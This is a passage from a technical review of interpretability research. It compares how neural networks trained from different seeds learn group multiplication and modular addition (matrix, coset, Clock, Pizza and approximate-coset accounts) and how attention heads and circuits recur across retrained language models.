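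The order in which networks learned representations also varied. The main S5 network learned the sign representation after about 250 passes through the data and the standard representation after about 50,000. The sign also came first on average over the 50 seeds. But on C118, which has a sign representation because 118 is even, one network learned the sign first, two learned six frequencies before the sign, and one never used it.

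Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. They had expected networks to prefer representations of low dimension. Dimension had some influence but could not explain why the standard representation was so much more common than standard-sign, which has the same dimension. They recommend checking many networks before claiming to know how a behavior arises, since they would have found only two of the six useful representations of S5 if they had studied their main network alone.

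### The coset account

The case for weak universality depends on the networks sharing an algorithm, but other researchers doubted that they used the proposed one. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the one-hidden-layer experiment with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of permutations of six objects. They concluded that the networks never multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

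Their explanation uses subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in S5 that leave the object in position 5 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset. The cosets of a subgroup divide the group into parts of equal size. With the fixed element on the left, the cosets in this example sort the 120 permutations by where they move the object in position 5. With the fixed element on the right, they sort them by where the object that ends up in position 5 started.

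A hidden unit can use cosets to test one fact about the product ab, for example whether it moves the object in position 5 to position 1. This happens exactly when b moves the object to some position j and a moves it on from j to 1. The unit adds one number for a and one for b:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for a, if a moves j to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number for b, if b moves 5 to j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

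The sum is zero if the two positions match, which means ab moves 5 to 1. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. ReLU removes the negative sums, but a second unit with all signs reversed can detect them. When either unit is active, ab does not move 5 to 1, and the output weights favor candidates that also don't move 5 to 1. Together, units for all 25 combinations of starting and final position identify the permutation.

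Stander and colleagues measured how much a unit's input from a or b varies within the cosets of a subgroup, relative to its overall variation. They searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the one that gave each unit the lowest relative variation. For more than 99.2 percent of units, the input varied less within cosets than overall, and for most of these it hardly varied within cosets. Removing the units whose input did not vary less within cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

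They also intervened on the S5 networks. Reversing the sign of the input from a or b alone reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 percent, as expected if the units detect when the two inputs cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative sums positive instead of setting them to zero, reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm does not predict that units are constant on cosets. Stander and colleagues add that representations and subgroups do not correspond one to one. Units for the same subgroup matched one representation in some networks and a different one in others. Under Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm, these would be two circuits, although Stander and colleagues consider their behavior identical.

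They explain the match between logits and traces as a side effect of counting cosets. For the subgroups that keep one position fixed, the number of left cosets containing both ab and c is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place. The trace of the standard representation is that number minus one. Comparing logits with traces therefore cannot show whether a network multiplies matrices or counts cosets.

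Networks trained from different seeds differed under this account too. Every network had a few sign units and at least a few units for subgroups that keep one position fixed, but many also had units for other subgroups, sometimes only one or two per subgroup. So Chughtai and colleagues' finding that the seed affects which components a network learns does not depend on their explanation of what those components do.

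### A combined account and its proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the units. In all 100 one-hidden-layer networks they trained on S5, each unit worked with a single representation and was nearly constant on cosets. They also proved that a function with both properties must have a specific form.

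That form depends on a set of points that the representation's matrices permute. In the standard representation of S5, the smallest such set is the five evenly spaced points. Each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of points from the set. The input b moves one point, the inverse of a moves the other, and the unit subtracts their coordinates along a fixed direction. The difference is zero if both points end up in the same place. The numbers in the table above are examples of these coordinates. Each coordinate depends only on where its point ends up, so it is constant on cosets. The coordinates also come from the representation's matrices, which ties the unit to that representation.

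A complete circuit has at least one unit for every pair, all using the same direction. For the standard representation, Wu and colleagues' formula for the logit of candidate c then simplifies to

constant − Σ ReLU(v_g(j) − v_j), with g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

The sum runs over the five positions j, v_j is the coordinate of point j, and g(j) is the position g moves j to. If c is the right answer, g is the identity and the sum is zero. If the five coordinates are all different, every other candidate gets a penalty. With the coordinates 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the penalty is 2 if g swaps positions 1 and 2, and 8 if it swaps positions 1 and 5. The trace is the same for both swaps, which is a likely reason why traces explained only about 60 percent of the logits in some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks.

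The formula also accounts for the effect of the absolute value. The differences v_g(j) − v_j sum to zero, so the positive ones contribute half of the total absolute difference. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles the penalties, which reduces the loss of a network that already gives the right answers.

This account also offers an explanation for why networks learn the standard representation more often than standard-sign. The smallest suitable set has five points for the standard representation and ten for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the first and 100 for the second. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations of S5 by the size of their smallest set matches how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned them, while ranking them by dimension does not.

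Wu and colleagues tested the three accounts by trying to turn each into a proof of a network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the account exactly, calculates the margin between the right answer's logit and the next highest, and derives an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. If the margin exceeds the limit, the real network must also be right. Running the network on all 14,400 inputs gives its exact accuracy without any account of how it works, so a useful account has to make the proof faster than that.

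Wu and colleagues' own account gave a guarantee of at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network, because it does not specify which numbers the cosets receive or how the output weights use them. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation, since their translation of the coset account into a proof may have been too pessimistic. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it does not explain how the ReLU units multiply.

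They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks trained on addition mod 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so the coset account cannot apply unless one allows approximate cosets, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* does. Every intervention changed performance in the same direction as on S5. The results are therefore compatible with the coset account but offer little support for it over other mechanisms that depend on cancellation.

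The combined account holds for only about half of the networks. In many of the others, the direction varied from unit to unit or some pairs of points had no unit. One of Chughtai and colleagues' S5 networks must have lacked units for some pairs if it worked this way, because it used the standard representation, standard-sign and a five-dimensional one, and complete circuits for the first two would take up 125 of its 128 hidden units, leaving three for the third. Wu and colleagues found that networks with varying directions had a higher loss and larger weights. They suspect that these training runs ended in a poor solution by chance. If so, the seed also affects whether a network completes a circuit.

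## The case that these networks share one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that networks trained on modular addition all follow a single algorithm, even though Clocks, Pizzas and coset circuits look like separate solutions to closely related tasks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe this algorithm as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much the same team also denies that trained networks use the Clock in the way Zhong and colleagues described.

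### The exact theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem replaces one large remainder problem with several small ones. Suppose a number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 that satisfies both is 10. The theorem guarantees a unique answer whenever the small moduli have no common factor. The main text of the first paper misprints the 13 in this example as 3, but its appendix has the correct number.

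A network could therefore add mod 91 by adding mod 7 and mod 13. For 50 + 51, the remainders mod 7 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The remainders mod 13 are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 mod 13. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 mod 7 and 10 mod 13 is 10, which is also 101 − 91.

Cosines can do this sorting. With n = 91 and frequency 13, cos(2π · 13a/91) equals cos(2πa/7), so its value depends only on the remainder of a mod 7. This means 3, 10, 17 and the rest of their coset all get the same value. Frequency 7 does the same for remainders mod 13.

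If n is prime, it has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to apply the exact theorem when n was composite. But the networks often learned only one frequency that divided n, along with others that did not, and the units looked much the same for both kinds of frequency. They therefore adopted a looser notion of coset, which also works when n is prime.

### Approximate cosets

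Their account assumes that each hidden unit is a "simple neuron", which receives the sum of two cosines of the same frequency f:

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t)), where w = 2πf/n.

The cosines peak at a = s and b = t. The unit's outgoing weight to candidate c is proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)). If a is near s and b is near t, the unit is strongly active and favors candidates near s + t.

"Near" means near on the circle of frequency f, where consecutive numbers may be far apart. To list the numbers in their order around the circle, McCracken and colleagues calculate a step size d. If f and n have no common factor, d is the number for which f · d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 59 and f = 17, the step size is 7, because 17 · 7 = 119 = 2 · 59 + 1. Counting 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on moves around the circle one fifty-ninth of a turn at a time. After this remapping, units of all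 frequencies show the same single slow wave. McCracken and colleagues illustrate this with units from Zhong and colleagues' Model A and Model B, which look alike once remapped.

An approximate coset is a run of numbers in the new order, such as 45, 52, 0, 7, 14. At frequency 17, these numbers all have cosines of at least 0.977, while the cosine for 1 is −0.237. In an exact coset, the cosines would all be equal.

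The Clock adds up the scores from several frequencies, which takes the place of intersecting the cosets in the exact theorem. Model A has the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, with step sizes of 7, 20 and 55 (the same as 4 backward). The table shows the scores for the right answer and for candidates one step away at each frequency, assuming each frequency contributes equally to the Clock logit.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
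|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.994 | −0.618 | 0.185 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.994 | 0.862 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.289 | 0.994 | 1.86 |

No wrong candidate at any distance has a total above 1.94.

### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies are enough if a network picks them at random. They want the right answer to lead every wrong one by more than δm, where m is the number of frequencies and also the right answer's total score. This happens with a probability of at least ρ if

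m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 59, a probability of 0.95 and a margin of δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 + 4.61 = 12.76 and the denominator is 2.45, which gives 5.21, so six frequencies are enough. The right answer then scores 6, and with 95 percent probability every wrong answer scores less than 5.4.

The required number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n, because each added frequency makes a wrong candidate much less likely to score high at all of them. With these settings, doubling n adds only about 0.57 to the bound. The number required by the exact theorem also grows at most logarithmically, since n has at most log₂ n prime factors.

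McCracken and colleagues call the bound a theorem, but their proof is a heuristic argument. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which they admit is a bad approximation for candidates far from the right answer, and it assumes that all frequencies contribute equally. The bound also isn't the minimum number of frequencies needed, since Model A's three frequencies already give a lead of 1.06 out of 3 in the calculation above, or about 0.35, which is more than three times the margin of 0.1.

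Experiments by McCracken and colleagues support the logarithmic growth. They trained networks with moduli from single digits to several thousand, both prime and composite, and logarithmic curves closely fit the number of learned frequencies. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used every available frequency (29 for n = 59). Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, but the team doesn't know why.

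### How much the evidence supports the template

In the most informative test, McCracken and colleagues fitted a simple neuron to every first-layer unit, replaced the units with these fits and checked whether the network still answered every pair correctly. They trained ten networks with different seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and counted a combination as a success only if all ten passed. Large parts of the grid succeeded, both for transformers and for networks without attention, with one to four layers. In later transformer layers, many units also contained a term that depends on the sum a + b, so two separate cosines no longer described them.

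Other researchers have found similar units. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each unit in two-layer networks trained on a generalized form of modular addition settled on a single frequency, with an output phase equal to the sum of its two input phases. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the output of each such unit as a noisy vote, with errors that cancel across units when their phases are spread evenly.

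But networks do not always learn simple neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one hidden unit can train without converging to a single frequency. McCracken and colleagues themselves found units that mixed several frequencies in about a quarter of their runs, although deleting whole groups of these units in one network hardly changed its accuracy.

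McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets, but their definition of an approximate coset allows a run of numbers of almost any length. They note in the proof that every sinusoidal function meets the condition, so we learn nothing more about the network from the theorem once we know that these neurons are sinusoidal.

McCracken and colleagues' evidence on exact cosets is hard to weigh because they count two opposite results as support for their account, which therefore excludes very little. With n = 66, networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies. McCracken and colleagues call this strong evidence that networks try to imitate the exact theorem. With n = 91, they trained networks from 100,000 random seeds and found that all frequencies were about equally common, as they were for the prime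 number 89. They take this as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli.

Across the 100,000 seeds, the frequencies a network learned were correlated. Networks that had learned frequency 2, for example, were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the theorem's requirement that the moduli have no common factor, because related frequencies tend to favor the same wrong candidates.

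McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn exact or approximate coset circuits. They rely on Stander and colleagues' results for permutation groups, which Wu and colleagues found to be compatible with other mechanisms too. McCracken and colleagues didn't test any groups between the cyclic and permutation groups.

A language model appears to split addition in a similar way. In *a geometric calculator*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes units in Meta's model Llama that help answer questions such as which month comes sixteen months after August. Some units work on the sum mod 2 and others mod 5, and together they carry out the addition. This finding is about one model, so it doesn't show whether another training run would divide the work in the same way.

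### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined all the first-layer units of one frequency together. Each pair (a, b) gives every unit in the group an input, so it corresponds to one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units. They worked out the shape that these points form. With phases φ and ψ in place of the shifts, a simple neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

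If the two phases are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ.

The expressions in parentheses are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm. All units with equal phases therefore depend on the same two numbers, however many units there are, and the points fill a flat disc.

If the phases are independent, the units depend on four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one angle gives a and the other gives b. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the torus as common to all their networks, which use either the torus itself or a linear projection of it.

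The theorem's assumptions exclude the Clock's representation, a circle with the coordinates cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). A simple neuron's input is a function of a plus a function of b, so its total over two pairs (a, b) stays the same if the pairs swap their b values. The Clock's cosine coordinate doesn't have this property. On the 12-hour circle of frequency 1, cos(w(a + b)) is 1 for both (0, 0) and (6, 6), a total of 2, but −1 for both (0, 6) and (6, 0), a total of −2. The theorem assumes simple neurons, so only experiments can show whether networks with learned attention have them.

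The torus behaves differently from the disc once the units apply ReLU. The input of a simple neuron can also be written as a product:

2 · cos((w(a + b) + φ + ψ)/2) · cos((w(a − b) + φ − ψ)/2).

If the phases are equal, the second cosine is the same for every unit and shrinks to zero when a and b are opposite each other. This is the Pizza's weakness. If the phases are independent, the second cosine is small for some units and large for others, and its effect averages out. With many units, the logit becomes proportional to

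cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is exactly the Clock's logit, although no attention head has multiplied anything. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof that ReLU networks with independent phases solve the task with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

### What the trained networks look like

The strongest evidence against a sharp division comes from Zhong and colleagues' own published models. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the inputs to one group of units from each model, frequency 17 in Model A and frequency 21 in Model B. In both groups, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. This was expected for Model A, because constant attention adds the embeddings. But the units from Model B, which was supposed to be a Clock, received something close to a Pizza's midpoint.

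A network without attention that concatenated the two embeddings gave a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four dimensions.

To find out how typical these cases are, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, according to their appendix. For each unit, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly. After remapping, this pair lies on or near the diagonal a = b if the unit's phases are equal. They compared the architectures by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero if they are identical. The table includes the same comparison for Zhong and colleagues' two measures.

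| Architectures compared | Strongest pair | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Learned attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

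The strongest pairs are in very similar locations in networks with the two kinds of attention, although the small difference is statistically significant. In networks with concatenated embeddings, by contrast, the strongest pairs are scattered over the whole torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds for each architecture and depth. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and encloses a hollow space. In the first layer, networks with either kind of attention or with added embeddings mostly formed discs, while those with concatenated embeddings formed a torus. Later layers turned these shapes into circles, sometimes with more discs in between. The method has trouble detecting small holes, and all the discs they checked by hand in the logits were actually rings with a small hole.

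### Why the older measures separated the models

Gradient symmetricity still distinguishes constant from learned attention quite well, with a distance of 0.775, although there was some overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed it for all 59³ combinations of two inputs and a candidate, rather than the sample of 100 that Zhong and colleagues had used, so a small sample can't explain the separation.

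They argue that the two measures detect whether a unit's phases differ, not whether the network multiplies. If the phases are equal, a small change in either embedding affects each unit in the same way, so the gradients match. If the phases differ, so do the gradients, and the logits depend less on a − b. Networks with learned attention can make their phases differ more easily than networks with constant attention can, and their scores range widely between the extremes.

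The networks with concatenated embeddings are good evidence for this explanation. They have no attention, so they can't multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b before the hidden layer. But they have the low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance of a Clock, so a network can have these scores without being a Clock.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained on addition mod 31 with several learning rules. Adding Pizza terms to a Clock-like description of these networks raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for an artificial Pizza. Both results are evidence against the Pizza, but they can't distinguish a Clock from a torus because the two produce the same logits.

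The claim that the Clock does not occur naturally is too strong. In networks with learned attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few first-layer units that received a term in a + b, which simple neurons can't have. They conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity and leaves most of the multiplication to the ReLU units. This fits Nanda and colleagues' main network, where the attention heads did only part of the multiplication. Networks with learned attention may therefore often combine a little of the Clock with more of something like the Pizza.

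The two papers' conclusions are also less uniform than their titles suggest. The second paper's main text calls the attention networks and the networks with added embeddings nearly the same, but its appendix concludes that the attention networks are far from simple vector addition. Different columns of the table above support the two statements.

### What one name for both leaves out

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbors of a starting point before moving further out. One program may use a linked list and another a queue, and their machine code can look quite different. Similarly, McCracken and colleagues write, "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute a network's features. At this stage they accepted that the circuits differ and claimed only that a common template covers them. The second paper makes the stronger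 claim that the two attention architectures have equivalent representations.

In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues also place their algorithm at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves, as opposed to the algorithmic level, which concerns how the system solves it. All networks that add correctly solve the same problem, so agreement at the computational level would be unremarkable. But the template is more specific than that, because it excludes memorizing the table of sums, which could also succeed, and any other method that does not combine periodic features.

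But describing the networks by their shared algorithm leaves out much of what a researcher would need to know before intervening on one, including its frequencies, which still vary from seed to seed. Deleting frequency 17 would remove one of Model A's three main circles but would have no effect on a network that never learned that frequency. He et al. trace each unit's final frequency to its starting weights.

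The template also omits the difference between disc and torus. The Pizza's signal nearly vanishes for numbers almost opposite each other on the circle, such as 0 and 26 at frequency 17 in Model A, but an ideal torus circuit with the same frequency would produce as strong a signal for this pair as for any other. With all other frequencies deleted, the disc network should make errors at particular differences between a and b, as Zhong and colleagues observed in Model A, but the torus network should not.

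Some researchers accept both descriptions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites the Pizza algorithm as proof that several algorithms can solve the same task, but also credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying all the known addition algorithms. These claims are compatible if "algorithm" means a sequence of steps in the first claim and a general template in the second. Networks with different seeds and architectures can then share the template and still differ in their frequencies, their phases and how much of the multiplication their attention heads do.

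## Attention heads and circuits in language models trained from different seeds

Researchers can retrain a modular-addition network thousands of times and check it on every input. Language models cost far more to train and have too many possible inputs to check them all, so researchers compare seeds on a sample of prompts, often using models that another group trained and released.

Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the French company) trained GPT-2 Small from five seeds on the same public collection of web text. PolyPythias extends Pythia, a family of research models with copies saved throughout training, to fifty training runs. MultiBERTs is a set of retrained copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. According to *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studies of such sets have mainly examined the models' outputs, and much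 less whether their internal parts match.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Head numbers are arbitrary, so researchers first have to decide what makes a head in one model "the same" as a head in another. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, taking the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by their gene expression, activity and connections.

| Correspondence | Two heads correspond if they |
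|---|---|
| Function | do the same job |
| Timing | appear at a similar point in training |
| Position | sit in the same layer or at a similar relative depth |
| Relations | work with other components in the same way |
| Place in weight space | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott thinks only function is strictly necessary. The other four can strengthen the case, and they also let researchers describe how two circuits with the same function differ.

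His most promising candidates are induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "the cat" has occurred in a text and "the" comes up again, an induction head raises the score of "cat" as the next word. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes information from each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next one. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training. Their dependence on the earlier head adds no evidence, because it is part of their definition.

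### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott tested timing and position on a simpler kind of head, which gives most of its weight to the token just before the current one. He calls these 1-back heads. He used nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ran sentences from ten English stories through every model at 16 points in its training. A head's score for a sentence of n tokens is

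R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1).

The sum runs from the second token to the last, and A(i, j) is the weight the head gives to token j when it processes token i. The weights for each token i add up to 1, so a score of 0.8 means that on average 80 percent of the head's attention goes to the previous token.

In all four model sizes, the score of the best 1-back head rose steeply after about 1,000 training steps, when the models had processed some 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens. A single smooth curve explained 95 percent of the variance across all 36 models. In larger models, the score began rising slightly earlier, climbed faster and reached a higher level.

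The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will be closely correlated. Even models of different sizes reached 0.95. Most of the 16 checkpoints fall within the first 1,000 steps, so Trott could not have seen small differences in timing after that.

The position of 1-back heads varied more across seeds than the timing of their formation. In the smallest models, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, 1-back heads were somewhat more common in the middle layers, and attention to the previous token generally declined in later layers. When Trott instead divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, he found the same pattern in timing but not in position.

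A shift by one layer may make no difference to the model, because a head that passes information to an induction head only has to be in an earlier layer. If the induction head is in layer 5, layers 3 and 4 work equally well. But Trott measured only attention and did not delete any heads, so his results don't show whether the models use their 1-back heads in the same way, or at all.

Other work on Pythia supports this. Before the extra seeds were available, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed several circuits through training, including one for subject-verb agreement. According to Trott's summary, the circuits developed similarly in models of different sizes. This suggests that the data and the task strongly influence when a circuit forms, but the study didn't compare seeds.

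Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that link an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as "marinated" does for "lamb". They measured the heads' attention, then deleted candidate heads to test their function. These heads appeared in different layers in different seeds, so a researcher could expect to find one in a new training run but would have to search for it again.

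### Matching heads by their attention patterns

Bali, Stanley and colleagues made a much larger comparison for *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, without deciding in advance which kinds of head to look for. They trained models with two, four or eight layers and eight or sixteen heads per layer, with and without feedforward layers between the attention layers. Using two optimizers for each design gave 24 configurations, each trained from 50 seeds. They also trained the GPT-2 Small architecture from five seeds with each optimizer, for a total of 1,210 training runs across what they count as 26 architectures.

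To measure how stable a head is, they choose one run as the anchor and compare its heads with those of another run:

1. Run the same prompt through both models and record each head's attention pattern, the table of weights that every token gives to itself and to earlier tokens. Write each table as one long vector and compute the cosine similarity between the anchor head and every head in the same layer of the other model.
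2. Average each similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
4. Repeat this for all the other runs and average the results.

As a formula, the stability of head h is

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₙ maxⱼ [average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_j,n)],

where N is the number of runs and A_j,n is the pattern of head j in run n. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same pattern in that layer. Reordering the heads doesn't affect the score, because any head in the layer can be the match.

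In the eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, trained with Adam, the average stability score was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Other deep configurations showed the same dip, and in models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40 and 80 percent of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

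Bali and colleagues checked whether the missing heads were in another layer. When they allowed matches from any layer, the scores rose only slightly and the dip remained. Most of the best matches still came from about the same depth, although middle-layer heads matched heads in neighboring layers more often than other heads did.

Several anchor heads can have the same best match, so if all eight heads in a layer have similar patterns, one similar head in the other run gives all of them a high score. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are the most distinct. Part of the dip may therefore arise because a distinctive head is harder to match than one of eight near-copies. The dip would still matter to people who study circuits, because they tend to single out heads with distinctive patterns.

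Prompt length also affects how similar two heads appear. If one head gives all its weight to the previous token and another gives all its weight to the current token, their patterns on a prompt of n tokens agree only at the first token, which has nothing before it. Their cosine similarity is therefore 1/n, or 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from five to fifty tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the drop may occur because the forced agreement at the first token contributes less to the similarity in longer prompts.

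### Weight decay and the residual stream

The second optimizer, AdamW, adds a form of weight decay to Adam. It made heads clearly more stable across seeds in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but had little effect on shallow models with ordinary layers. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed. Two training recipes can therefore produce models that predict text about equally well but whose heads vary by different amounts from seed to seed.

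Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.96 to almost zero. The two-layer models are uninformative here because a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1.

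They also found that the residual stream was much more stable across seeds than the heads. They measured its stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs, so Theiss and colleagues' doubts about such tables apply. CKA scores also aren't on the same scale as the similarity of attention patterns, so the size of the gap means little.

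The fifth kind of correspondence is place in activation space. Bali and colleagues mapped the heads from all configurations based on how each head's outputs vary between prompts. Heads at similar relative depths lay close together, regardless of how many layers their models had. Relative depth therefore gives some information about how a head's outputs vary, but many different heads share the same depth.

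### What attention patterns leave out

An attention pattern shows which positions a head takes information from, but not what information it takes or how later layers use it. Two heads' patterns would match perfectly if both heads gave all their weight to the previous token, even if one passed on which token it was and the other only whether it began with a capital letter. Heads with different patterns may also have the same effect on the output.

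Bali and colleagues tested function by deleting each head of the anchor run in turn and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative with depth, so in deeper layers the less stable heads tended to be more important. These correlations don't justify how firmly the paper's abstract states the result, especially since many of the layers had only eight heads. If the trend is real, the heads that matter most in one training run may be among the hardest to find in the next.

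Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, relate heads to predictions in another way. They used a small attention-only model with two layers of eight heads and trained it from four seeds. They then considered small random changes to a head's weights and asked whether the changes that made the model worse overall also made a particular next token less likely. Their measure, the susceptibility, is

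χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss from changing the head, loss on this token − overall loss).

A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction. With 16 heads, each token in its context gets 16 values. Wang and colleagues turned these into a two-dimensional map on which tokens with similar values lie close together.

Tokens of the same kind, such as numerals, word endings or repeated sequences, formed regions on the map. These regions were in similar places for all four seeds and developed similarly during training. An earlier study used susceptibilities to identify the heads of the induction circuit in the same four models, so that circuit also recurred across seeds.

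This is good evidence that the four runs ended up with a similar overall organization, but weaker evidence about how computation is divided among individual heads. At the end of training, a single axis accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the main model's susceptibilities, and a token's place on that axis depends on its average susceptibility over all heads. Two models could produce similar maps mainly because they favor or suppress the same tokens, even if different heads are mostly responsible.

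### Interchange interventions and circuit size

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use interchange interventions to find which components determine a model's answer. They take two inputs with different answers, a base and a donor. They run the model on the donor and save the activations of a chosen set of components. Then they run it on the base, replacing those components' activations with the saved ones. If the model now gives the donor's answer, the set carries the information that decides between the two answers.

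The success rate of a set S, written μ(S), is the share of such trials in which the answer switches. Circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ:

M(τ) = min { |S| : μ(S) > τ }.

He and colleagues first applied this to 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running state in their hidden units. Each network had six hidden units and learned to tell whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 gave the right answer for every sequence of six digits.

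Suppose the base starts with 110, which has an even number of ones, and the donor with 100, which has an odd number. After these three digits, the researchers overwrite some of the base's hidden units with the donor's values and let the network read three more digits, say 010. The full base sequence has three ones and the full donor sequence has two, so the intervention succeeds if the network answers "even". They calculated the success rate for each of the 64 subsets of hidden units over all 512 combinations of digits. To reach a success rate of 0.9, ten networks needed two units overwritten, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

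The threshold is less demanding here than it may seem, because overwriting nothing would succeed about half the time. In half of the combinations, the base and donor starts are both odd or both even, so the answer should stay the same.

### Six versions of GPT-2 Small

The language-model experiment by He and colleagues used the standard indirect-object identification task. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". In the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink instead, so the answer is "John". They overwrote the outputs of attention heads only at the last position, which leaves out any heads that act at earlier words.

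They tested OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and the five Mistral models on 2,048 pairs of prompts. For each model, they chose the 14 most influential heads and tried all 16,384 subsets. They also tried each of the 144 heads alone and every pair, to make sure they had not missed a smaller circuit. In the table, 8.4 means head 4 of layer 8, both counted from zero.

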